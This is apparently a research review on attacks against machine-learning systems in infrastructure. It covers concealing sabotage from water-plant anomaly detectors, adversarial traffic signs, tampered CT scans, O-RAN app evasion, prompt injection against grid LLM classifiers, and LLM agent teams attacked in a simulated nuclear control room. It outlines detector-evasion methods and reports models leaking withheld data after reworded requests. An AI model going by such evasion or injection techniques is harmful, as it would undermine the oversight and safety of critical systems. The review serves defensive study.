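The main detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings and then rebuilds them. It raised an alarm when its rebuilding error exceeded a threshold set above 99.5% of the errors in the training data. To avoid alarms over single odd readings, it averaged the error over 45 minutes on BATADAL and 60 seconds on WADI. When nobody tried to hide the attacks, it flagged 60% of the attack readings on BATADAL and 68% on WADI. It also flagged about 1% of normal readings, which would mean about 14 minutes of false alarms a day on WADI.

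The attacker wants to keep manipulating pumps and valves while lowering the detector's recall. The table shows recall on WADI under three methods of concealment. Without concealment, recall is 0.68.

| Sensors the attacker can alter | Replay of old readings | Search that uses the detector | Learned network without the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
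| 40 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The search is a white-box method. It starts with the sensor whose reading differs most from its rebuilt value, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps the one that lowers the total error most. It repeats this until the error falls below the threshold or the attacker runs out of attempts. The learned network, the black-box method described earlier, learns from intercepted readings which values normally occur together.

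Replay does not preserve those relationships. As in the pipe example, old readings from some sensors do not fit the current readings from the rest, which adds a second inconsistency to the one the sabotage caused. On BATADAL, replaying readings from 25 of the 43 sensors to hide the attack raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94, so the detector caught most of the attack readings it would otherwise have missed.

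The 95% limit that Erba and colleagues give for replay fits BATADAL fairly well, although replaying the sensors of a single PLC lowered recall to 0.36. On WADI, replay caused extra alarms only when the attacker replayed between 15 and 60 of the 82 sensors. Replaying four sensors reduced recall to 0.44, probably because the old readings removed more disturbance than they added. The attacker in these trials could choose the most useful sensors, which is a generous assumption.

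A weaker attacker, who could read and alter only one PLC's sensors, still used the learned network to reduce recall to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. The method also transferred to two other types of neural-network detector on BATADAL, where recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18 when the attacker controlled every sensor. The method needs little data. For an attacker with only 16 hours of WADI recordings, the paper reports a recall of 0.24 in one place and 0.50 in another, both below 0.68.

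On a laptop, the learned network took about 5 milliseconds to alter a set of WADI readings. The search averaged 0.6 seconds but varied widely, so it would sometimes have missed a one-second deadline.

For the live test, Erba and colleagues installed the detector at WADI, trained it on 15 hours of normal operation and had it read 62 sensors every 10 seconds. In seven hours without an attack, it raised two false alarms of 10 minutes each. They then manipulated the plant's equipment five times, for 1 to 22 minutes each time. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, but none when the attacker concealed them using either the search or the learned network.

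This showed that the attacks can keep pace with a running plant. It did not test the constraints that made the experiments on recorded data informative, because the attacker in the live test could alter every reading, and the researchers simulated the changes instead of intercepting real signals. An attacker who can alter every reading could probably have done just as well by replaying old ones.

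Other work suggests that replay is weak only against some detectors. In *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), replaying 4 of 43 sensors cut a different detector's recall from 0.47 to about 0.01, because that detector missed inconsistencies between sensors. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) is closer to the WADI results. Reporting a constant water level still set off the alarm, but optimising the readings of a single flow sensor could hide an attack. According to Ennaji and colleagues, the attacker had to compromise an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors monitored at SWaT, the water-treatment testbed.

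It is hard to tell how much detectors have improved since. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.83 on SWaT recordings and 0.62 on WADI, the best WADI score among the methods it compared. The older autoencoder's precision and recall on WADI imply a higher F1 of 0.72. The newer detector is not necessarily worse, because the two studies prepared and scored the data differently. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* notes that such choices can change which detector ranks first. The WADI recordings also contain only 15 attacks, so a few that are hard to detect can shift the score considerably.

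### Altered road signs and commercial cars

Many cars now have a camera that recognises traffic signs and shows them to the driver, and some cars react to the signs automatically. Researchers have designed stickers that stop a sign-recognition model from detecting a stop sign, and posters that make it detect a sign that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions.

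*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, tested whether such results hold more widely. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. The researchers used three published methods for hiding signs and computed each attack on two substitute models, because manufacturers keep their own models secret. This gave 30 combinations of method, substitute, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, in sunshine, on the roof of a parking structure.

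Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.7%. In the original papers, the same attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% when transferred between research models. Both successes were against stop-sign detection in the same car, and each worked in all three runs. The reported transfer rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. One of the successful methods had a reported rate of 18.9%, while the method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the low success rate, because the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals, or better, in the original research settings.

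One cause is that cars can remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment of the approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. If the approach consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for a detection, and the attack succeeds in each with probability *x*, then

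chance of hiding a sign = *xᵐ*,

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*.

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign 97%. Most earlier papers averaged the success rate over the car's approach to the sign and would have reported 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to hiding attacks transferred between research models, the average success rate fell from 39% to 13%. The formula suggests that false signs are the greater danger, but the team did not test any on the cars.

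The formula treats the stretches as independent, although the same sunlight falls on the sign throughout. It also implies that the slow test speed made the attack less likely to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of one-second stretches would then succeed about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about two-thirds of the time at 30 mph. The low success rate in the test may therefore understate the risk on a road.

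Memory also explains only part of the result, since the one car without it was never fooled and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The secrecy and variety of commercial models probably matter too. Research models often share public training data and similar designs, so an attack computed on one is more likely to transfer to another than to a commercial model. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models to check this.

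### Tampered scans in a hospital

Hospital scans travel from the scanner to the radiologist over a network, where an attacker could alter them. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) studied this in *CT-GAN* with two experiments, one on a hospital's network and one on radiologists and software.

With a hospital's permission, researchers connected a small computer between a CT scanner and the network that stores its images. Installing it took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and confirmed that they could intercept and manipulate the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. The supplier of the hospital's imaging software, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

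The second experiment used public scans of real patients' lungs. The researchers trained one neural network to add nodules that look like cancer and another to replace nodules with healthy-looking tissue. Each network fills in a small cube of the scan to match the surrounding anatomy. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. The researchers also ran the scans through a cancer-screening program that had won a major competition in 2017.

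| Scans in the blind trial | Wrong diagnoses by the radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by the software |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| 20 unaltered | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

The paper states that the software misdiagnosed every patient whose scans were altered, but its results table shows that the software still found cancer in four of the patients whose nodules the researchers had removed from the scans. The radiologists judged that about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

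The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The warning helped somewhat with added cancers, which still deceived them in 60% or 70% of cases, but helped little with removed cancers, which deceived them in 87% or 90%. Different parts of the paper give different figures. The radiologists also marked some genuine scans as fake. Simpler tampering, in which malicious software pasted a saved picture of a tumour into a scan, was easy to spot. One radiologist identified all ten fakes but also rejected three of the ten genuine scans.

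By the definitions used for the other attacks, this is closer to data tampering than to evasion, because the alteration exploits no particular weakness in the screening model and fooled experienced people just as well. It matters for machine learning because a hospital might rely on software for a second opinion, and here the software was wrong in nearly all the same cases.

Mirsky and colleagues used a dummy in the hospital experiment, so they did not carry out the whole attack on a patient's scan. The radiologists worked without the earlier scans, symptoms and laboratory results that might contradict a false image. The exact rates were measured with 2019 software, and both screening programs and image generators have changed a great deal since then. The most reliable remedy the researchers propose, which does not depend on either, is for the scanner to attach a digital signature to each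 scan so that any later change can be detected. The standard file format for medical images already supported this in 2019, but they had not seen a hospital use it.

### Models that manage a mobile network

Some mobile operators are moving to open radio access networks (O-RAN), in which equipment from different manufacturers works together and outside companies can supply apps that manage the network. Many of these apps use machine learning and take their input from a shared database. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker has installed a malicious app, or found a badly configured one, that can write to this database.

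Their first target is an app that detects interference, such as a jammer's signal, in images of the radio spectrum. When the app finds interference, the network changes how it encodes data so that fewer transmissions fail. The attacker observes the app's inputs and outputs, trains a substitute model on them and uses it to compute changes to the images that should hide the jammer. The app works in a control loop that has to finish within a second.

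This deadline reversed the ranking of the attacks. On recorded images, with one of the substitutes and the largest alterations, computing a separate alteration for each image cut the app's accuracy to 38%. A single "universal" alteration, which the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image, cut it only to 60%. But each separate alteration took 1.4 seconds to compute, and the researchers estimated that 64.5% of the images would have passed unaltered, which implies that a new image arrived about every half second. With a more complex substitute, each alteration took 4 seconds, and an estimated 87.5% of the images would have passed unaltered.

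Gajjar and colleagues then ran both attacks on a working laboratory network with a phone connection, real radio signals and a jammer. The universal alteration stopped the app from detecting the interference, and the connection became slower and more error-prone. The separately calculated alterations had a weaker, less consistent effect, because the app was often right about the images they had missed.

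A second target, a power-saving app, switches off cells when demand is low. It makes decisions over minutes or hours, so deadlines matter less, although calculating separate alterations for 500 inputs took half an hour. In an emulator, the attack switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at a busy time, and simulated data speeds dropped. Adversarial training made the attacks on both apps harder but did not stop larger alterations.

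The assumption about access is somewhat doubtful, because O-RAN's rules require operators to authenticate apps and limit what they can write. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), the attacker is instead an untrusted cell that misleads a traffic-steering app. This attacker may need less access, because cells routinely report measurements to the network.

### Which attacks survived, and why

| Experiment | Real equipment | Simulated or assumed | Outcome |
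|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues | Plant, sensors and detector | Interception of the readings | Concealment still worked |
| Wang and colleagues | Cars, printed signs and daylight | Nothing in the attack itself | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| Mirsky and colleagues | Scanner and hospital network | Diagnosis took place separately, on public scans | Interception and deception both worked |
| Gajjar and colleagues | Radio link, jammer and interference app | Write access to the database | Only the precomputed attack worked reliably |

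The attacks that still worked in physical tests changed data after a sensor had measured it, so their alterations arrived exactly as the attacker had calculated them. The remaining problem was speed, which an attacker can solve by training a network or computing a universal alteration in advance. The sign attacks were the most exposed to physical conditions and lost the most effectiveness, because they had to work through a camera at changing distances and deceive the car repeatedly.

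That comparison is not entirely fair, because the sign attackers also knew the least about their targets. In the radio study, the attacker could observe the app's answers before attacking, and the water researchers had built or rebuilt every detector they attacked. Nobody has tested the learned concealment network against a commercial anomaly detector whose design the researchers did not know. It might lose effectiveness in transfer as the sign attacks did, though perhaps less, because two detectors for one plant learn the same physics.

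The route of the attack also affects which defences make sense. Authenticated sensor signals, signed scans and strict limits on who can write to a shared database would block all three surviving attacks where the attacker altered the data, without any change to the models. A camera cannot check a signature on a road sign, so combining many observations is the better protection there. However, a rule that accepts any single detection makes it harder to hide real signs but easier to pass off false ones.

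### Small plants and few trials

SWaT has only six stages, and its recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators over 11 days, according to *SRLR* (2025). A large utility has far more equipment, spread over many sites, and its demand changes with the season. The live detector at WADI trained on 15 hours of data, less than one daily cycle. A larger system might make an attack harder to detect, because its normal readings vary more, or easier, because more sensors would contradict the false readings.

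Researchers know the layouts of the testbeds well and could choose the best sensors to attack. An intruder at an unfamiliar plant would have to work out which readings matter, and might set off alarms while doing so.

The samples are also small. Three failures in three trials do not show that a sign attack never works on a particular car, since an attack that succeeds 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The 84 failures across all 28 unsuccessful combinations are stronger evidence, but only that attacks rarely succeed overall. The live water test had five manipulations, and the scan study had three radiologists.

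None of these experiments attacked the models of a working, full-scale utility, where a mistake could interrupt service. Most also followed the attack only as far as the model's output or slightly beyond. Erba and colleagues, for instance, recorded whether the detector raised an alarm, but did not measure whether an interlock would have stopped the pumps or how long an operator would have taken to notice a problem.

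## Experiments with language models in simulated control rooms

An attacker who targets a language model may only need to send an email, whereas the attackers in the physical experiments needed access to a sensor cable, a hospital network, a shared database or a road sign. A forecasting model takes in numbers from a fixed list of sources, but a language model is useful in a control room because it can read almost anything, including messages, manuals, vendors' notices and reports from the public. People outside the plant write much of this text, and any of it can carry a prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a better system prompt cannot remove this weakness.

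The harm an injected instruction can do depends on the model's job. A model that classifies reports can only choose from a short list of labels, so the worst result is a misfiled report. A model that gives advice does harm only if a person follows it, while a model that controls equipment can change the plant directly.

The assistants on sale to nuclear plants are advisers. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one that answers questions using regulatory guidance, technical reports and records of operating experience. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) goes further, describing an assistant for the Greek transmission grid that can propose actions and carry them out only after an operator approves.

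### Injected text in incident reports

In an early test of the simplest of these jobs, Li, Yang and Sun (*Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, 2024) asked five models whether short messages from public news mentioned an incident at a renewable energy facility. Slightly under half of the 423 messages did. With only a written prompt, the models answered correctly 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 88.5% for an earlier classifier trained for the task.

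The researchers then added a short instruction to the end of each message. The attacker knew the classifier's purpose and roughly what form its answers took, but could not see the answers. When the instruction called for "no", all five models missed every incident. Their accuracy was still 52%, because the remaining messages were unrelated. When the instruction called for "yes", four of the five models flagged almost every message.

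A third instruction, to reverse the answer, worked less well. A perfect reversal would have cut GPT-4's accuracy from 93.8% to 6.2%, but the model scored 43.4% and still recognised 91% of the incidents.

In a second test, the models acted as control-centre assistants that held utilities' metering data and were allowed to give out only summaries. All five refused a direct request for the data in all 100 tests, but revealed it in all 100 when the researchers reworded the request.

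These results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have replaced all five, and Li and colleagues tested no defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives more recent figures from a public competition, in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model failed at times, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The drop from nearly 100% does not measure progress directly, because the task was harder. The attacker had to make an agent take a harmful action and also conceal it.

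### A nuclear plant run by language models

The most detailed experiment on models that take actions comes from a South Korean company and the country's atomic energy research institute. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a text simulation of a nuclear plant and had a team of LLM agents run its control room. The simulator updates 14 quantities, such as coolant temperature and steam pressure, and 11 subsystems at every step.

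The team has five roles. A senior reactor operator has final authority, a reactor operator and a turbine operator run the two main sides of the plant, a field operator carries out minor tasks, and a safety adviser reviews decisions independently. In each run, one model plays all five roles.

An attacker can send the team messages through four channels, which represent an outsider, someone posing as an insider, a compromised supplier and a compromised AI assistant that the operators consult. A session allows up to ten messages. After each one, the attacker receives a brief summary of its effect and can adapt the next.

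Fixed rules assign each proposed action a level of authority, based on the type of action, the equipment involved and the state of the plant. The simulator always blocks certain actions, such as bypassing a safety system. Minor actions take effect at once, and major ones need approval from a "human console", a small program that also follows fixed rules.

Lee and colleagues measured harm by the plant's condition, using six critical safety functions from nuclear practice: control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, a working heat sink, an intact coolant system, an intact containment building and control of radioactivity. The simulator marks each function as intact, degraded or lost, and an attack counts as successful only if at least one is lost. Many other tests ask a second language model to judge whether a reply looks harmful. This judgement can be wrong because an agent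 may write something alarming but take no action, or agree to a disastrous valve setting in a polite reply that looks harmless.

### Four models and 149 attacks

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 35B each lost a safety function in 11.4% of the sessions, Gemma 4 26B in 12.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.7%. All four are small models, and larger ones might do better or worse.

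No session defeated all four models, but 50 of the 149, about a third, defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues call the failures "nearly disjoint" and suggest that a plant could gain a lot by combining different models. One can also work out from their counts how many sessions defeated two or three models, and compare this with the number expected if each model failed independently at its own rate.

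| Models defeated by the same session | Sessions expected if failures were independent | Sessions observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 99 |
| One | 46 | 37 |
| Two | 8 | 11 |
| Three | 0.7 | 2 |
| Four | 0.02 | 0 |

With failure rates near 10%, all four models would rarely fail in the same session by chance, so very little can be inferred from the fact that they never did. The failures overlapped slightly more than chance would predict, which makes "roughly independent" a better description than "nearly disjoint". This still supports combining the models, since four models with identical weaknesses would have failed in the same sessions.

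The benefit of using several models depends on how a plant combines them. If every model had to agree before an action went ahead, the attack would have succeeded in none of the 149 sessions. If three out of four were enough, it would have succeeded in two. If each model could act alone in its own part of the plant, an attacker would need to defeat only one, and the attack would have succeeded in 50 sessions, about three times as many as against a typical single model. These figures are extrapolations, because nobody ran a mixed panel, and four teams that respond differently soon face different plant conditions.

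A veto can also block necessary actions. If each model wrongly refused 5% of them, independently of the others, a panel of four that required unanimity would refuse about 19%. During a coolant leak, when the crew must authorise emergency cooling, a wrong refusal could be as dangerous as a wrong action.

Other evidence suggests that the models in a real panel would fail together more often than these four did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. That study measured ordinary mistakes, but attacks also transfer between models. In the 2026 competition, attacks that beat the most robust models transferred to others 44% to 81%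 of the time, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that models from the same provider tended to share weaknesses. An attacker who knew that a plant used a panel would look for messages that fool several models at once.

### Why replayed attacks understate the danger

A replay sends every model the same messages in the same order, so differences in the results come from the models rather than from chance differences in the attack. But a real attacker would adapt to the team's replies, whereas the replayed messages are fixed, so a later message may respond to an answer the team never gave.

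For *N* recorded attacks *a₁* to *a_N*, the replay measures

(1/*N*) Σ *S(aᵢ, m)*,

where *S(a, m)* is 1 if attack *a* makes model *m* lose a safety function and 0 otherwise. The worst case is the maximum of *S(a, m)* over every attack that someone could devise, and a single success is enough to make it 1. It is already 1 for all four models, so the practical question is how quickly an attacker can find an attack that works. Even someone with only an 8.7% chance per session would succeed at least once in ten independent sessions about 60% of the time.

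Lee and colleagues also tested two of the four models against fresh attacks, in which an attacking model adapted each message to the team's behaviour. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of these sessions, about twice its rate in the replay. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 37.5%, more than four times its replay rate. Haiku, the safest of the four models in the replay, was therefore the less safe of the two under fresh attack.

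Adaptation probably does not explain the whole gap. The replay set came from a collection that left out sessions with fewer than three attack messages. Almost all successful attacks worked within the first three messages, so this probably removed many of the fastest ones. Some recordings also came from attacks on a different model. Even the higher figures are not an upper limit, because a single attacking model wrote all the messages and a skilled person might do better.

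### Defences that helped in one setting and not in another

The fresh attacks covered eight settings. The plant started either in normal operation or with a small coolant leak, ten additional guardrails were all on or all off, and the safety adviser was absent or present without veto power. The guardrails included checks on who had sent a message and a requirement to cite a procedure. Each figure is the share of sessions, out of about 72, in which the plant lost a safety function.

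| Start | Guardrails | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | Absent | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Normal | Off | Present | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | Absent | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | Present | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Leak | Off | Absent | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Leak | Off | Present | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Leak | On | Absent | 29.2% | 44.4% |
| Leak | On | Present | 29.2% | 33.3% |

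On average, the guardrails lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 27.1% to 20.2% and raised Haiku's from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the same defence can help one model and harm another. They suggest that the guardrails act on structured outputs, such as a formal request to change a setting, and that Haiku more often put harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails did not catch. The adviser was also a language model, and Haiku approved many requests in that role that GPT-5.4 mini rejected.

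The evidence that defences help unevenly is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. With 72 sessions per setting, chance alone can easily shift the difference between two settings by 8 points, and sometimes by 16. Haiku's increase of 2.1 points is far too small to be evidence of harm. Its rise from 33.3% to 43.1% when the adviser was added to the guardrails in normal operation could also be due to chance, and adding the adviser lowered Haiku's rate in the other three comparisons.

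Only GPT-5.4 mini showed changes large enough to stand out. Adding the adviser to the guardrails in normal operation cut its rate from 20.8% to 1.4%, but adding the adviser without guardrails during a leak raised it from 23.6% to 40.3%. The effect of a defence may therefore depend as much on the state of the plant as on the model. Each setting used a single random seed, and Lee and colleagues want the largest effects repeated before anyone relies on them.

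In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) used a simulated grid and found that a safety check run by conventional software outside the model offers little independent protection when it receives the same corrupted telemetry as the agent.

### How closely this resembles a staffed plant

Lee and colleagues describe their plant as an abstract simulator rather than an accurate model of a reactor. Most of its alarms go off when a single quantity crosses a threshold, and the tests covered only two of its four starting conditions. The results therefore concern how a team of models behaves under pressure and are weak evidence about how often a real reactor would be damaged.

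The main results also lack a comparison with teams that nobody attacked, which might mishandle a coolant leak on their own. This probably matters little for Haiku, because its average rate was about 37% from a normal start and 38% with a leak. GPT-5.4 mini's average rose from about 17% to 31%, and some of that increase could reflect the difficulty of the accident.

The simulation differs most from a real control room at the human console, where a program with fixed rules takes the operator's place. The program never gets tired or gives in to a persuasive explanation, but it also cannot become suspicious, telephone the supposed sender or walk over to look at a gauge. This substitution could make the simulated plant either safer or less safe than a staffed one.

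Research on people who work with AI advice gives some reason to think that human approval is a weaker safeguard than the word implies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a trial in which 2,784 participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work. An operator with forty alarms on the screen is under more pressure than the people in either study.

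Replacing the rules with another language model would not obviously solve the problem. In *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents played the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The agents passed only 43.5% and 52.6% of the plausibility checks on their behaviour, even though a hidden moderator steered them back whenever they drifted from the historical pattern.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) put four groups of 23 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and gave one group an AI assistant. Repeating the experiment with an assistant that an attacker had misled would show how often people approve a dangerous recommendation and how long they take to notice that something is wrong.

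## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

Experiments can show what an attacker could do to a model, but not whether anyone has attacked one in a working power station, hospital or railway. The evidence on that comes from public incident records and surveys of the people who build and protect models. Both provide limited evidence, and neither was designed mainly to study infrastructure.

### How cases enter the records

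MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS also describes cases in which people have used these techniques. The cases come from "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises" (MITRE, 2024). In red teaming, specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, so a case in ATLAS may have had no victim.

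Since October 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Each grade applies across industries, so a technique that criminals have used against a shop's chatbot counts as realized even if nobody has tried it on a waterworks.

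The collection held 33 cases at that point and 57 by August 2026, according to EC-Council, a company that trains security staff. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes monthly releases, wider coverage of language models and agents, and new ways for outsiders to propose cases. The sixteen organisations that contributed to this work include a hospital chain, a telecoms company and the controller manufacturer Siemens, but no electricity, water or rail company.

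Some incidents never reach the public catalogue. Anyone can report one to MITRE through a separate sharing scheme, but only a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised details.

The AI Incident Database held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Journalists, users and researchers submit incidents, and editors review them. An event qualifies if an AI system had a part in harm or near-harm, whether or not an attacker was involved, so the database covers far more than security. The harms include discrimination and misinformation.

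According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), aviation inspired the database because incident reports have helped make flying safer. Airlines report their own near misses, but the database depends largely on press coverage, and an intruder who silently fools a detector inside a plant attracts none. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises the existing databases for collecting and categorising incidents unsystematically, so any count for a single infrastructure sector is unreliable.

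### Ninety-three scenarios

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues searched ATLAS and the AI Incident Database for attackers' tactics. They describe their 93 scenarios as "real-world", but 55 come from research papers, 26 from ATLAS and only 12 from the AI Incident Database, where a keyword search had returned 254 possible attacks.

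The most common tactic is attack staging, which occurs 30 times. In this tactic the attacker prepares the attack, for example by training a substitute model or computing altered inputs. Impact, the final harm to the model or its users, occurs 21 times, and resource development, such as obtaining tools and accounts, occurs 15 times. These counts do not seem to cover all 93 scenarios, because the published mapping includes only 14 of the 55 papers. All 14 involve staging, so nearly half of the staging occurrences come from academic work rather than from incidents.

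Foundjem and colleagues also linked 13 tactics to the stages of a model's life. Adding up their links gives these totals:

| Stage | Tactics linked to it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Testing | 11 |
| Use on new inputs | 11 |
| Training | 10 |
| Data collection | 8 |
| Preparing the data | 5 |
| Choosing the model's input features | 5 |
| Monitoring | 3 |

They made these links by reading ATLAS's descriptions of the tactics. The totals therefore show how many kinds of attacker behaviour could affect a stage, not how often attackers have attacked it.

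*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis, used 89 scenarios, although the parts it lists add up to 88. Sixty came from the AI Incident Database and 13 from papers. By 2025, 12 came from the database and 55 from papers, even though the database had grown. Attacks cannot have disappeared from it, so either the researchers became stricter or one of the studies mislabelled its sources. Either way, the number of recorded "attacks" depends heavily on who classifies the records. The most frequent target also changed, from convolutional networks, which mostly process images, to the transformers behind language models.

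### Sorting the incidents

The DHS distinguishes attacks that use AI from attacks that target it. Of the 12 incidents from the database, four used AI as a tool or weapon: a political manipulation campaign in India, a pro-Russian disinformation network, a bank theft with a cloned voice, and a drone attack in Libya. Another, the theft of $50 million from a cryptocurrency fund called the DAO, exploited a flaw in an ordinary program and involved no AI model.

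Four more entries concern language models. In two of these, members of the public manipulated a live service (a Twitter bot in one, Microsoft's Bing Chat in the other), and the other two describe tests of models. Two entries cover what seems to be the same research on Tesla's driver-assistance system. The last is about poachers who got past a South African game park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos. So outsiders may have attacked a model in service in three of the 12 cases, and none of the three involved a utility, a hospital or a transport system.

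The 26 ATLAS cases mostly concern malware detectors, spam filters, face recognition and chatbots. They include no confirmed attack on a model inside an operating utility, hospital or transport system either. These records stop in 2024 and are far from complete, so such an attack may have become public without appearing in them. The strongest candidates from the two collections follow, with one recent attack on energy equipment for comparison.

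| Case | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance | Researchers used small stickers on the road to steer a car towards the wrong lane | Evasion of a real transport product, but by researchers |
| Game park | Poachers got past a security system that used AI | Evasion only if they exploited what the model had learned |
| Foreign tax authority | Criminals deceived a face-recognition system | A real attack on a model's input, outside the three sectors |
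| PyTorch | Someone planted a malicious package among the components of a popular machine-learning toolkit | Conventional software compromise |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | A hacking group attacked wind, solar and similar installations | Conventional attack on OT, with no reported attack on a model |

The tax case has the best evidence of a real attacker and a real loss, which MITRE (2023) puts at more than $77 million. The criminals fed the system prepared video instead of live camera footage. This resembles the replayed pressure readings in the pipe example, because part of the weakness was an unprotected signal. But the video also had to pass the model's check that it showed the right living person, so the case is closer to evasion than a plain replay is.

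The Tesla research is the closest to infrastructure. Like some of the road-sign experiments, it shows that the technique can work on a commercial car, but it does not show that anyone has used it to cause a crash. The poachers' case is harder to classify because it was an attack on the model only if they had learned what the cameras failed to recognise, and they may simply have walked where there were no cameras.

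### What attackers of utilities did instead

Attackers have reached infrastructure by other routes. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026), an article for the World Economic Forum, Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, calls the Polish attack the first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy resources, the small generators and batteries spread across a grid. The case is relevant because operators are starting to use AI to optimise such equipment, but Lee does not report that the attackers touched a model.

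In August 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported a series of attacks on American water systems and on a British power plant. The attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The power plant shut down for four days without affecting the wider electricity supply. US officials had warned of an AI-generated script aimed at a type of controller that played a key role in the water attacks. Experts told Sabin that AI had not fundamentally changed how attackers break into such systems.

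The water cases were attacks on controllers, carried out at least partly with AI. Much less is known about the British plant, including what type of plant it was and which devices the hackers reached. One industrial security specialist had only medium confidence that the same group was behind both. If the plant used a learned detector, the public reports do not show whether the detector raised an alarm, missed the intrusion or was itself a target.

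### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover attacks that companies never publish, if someone in the company has noticed them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), an early and influential survey, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though at some one person did both jobs. The sample included ten cybersecurity organisations, five in health care and four in government, but no electricity, water or transport companies. The rest ranged from banks to a food processor. The published sector table adds up to 29, so one organisation may appear twice.

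Of the 28 organisations, 25 gave a usable answer about whether they secured their machine-learning systems, and only 3 of those said that they did. Six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem, and five said they had a working knowledge of it. One analyst named phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

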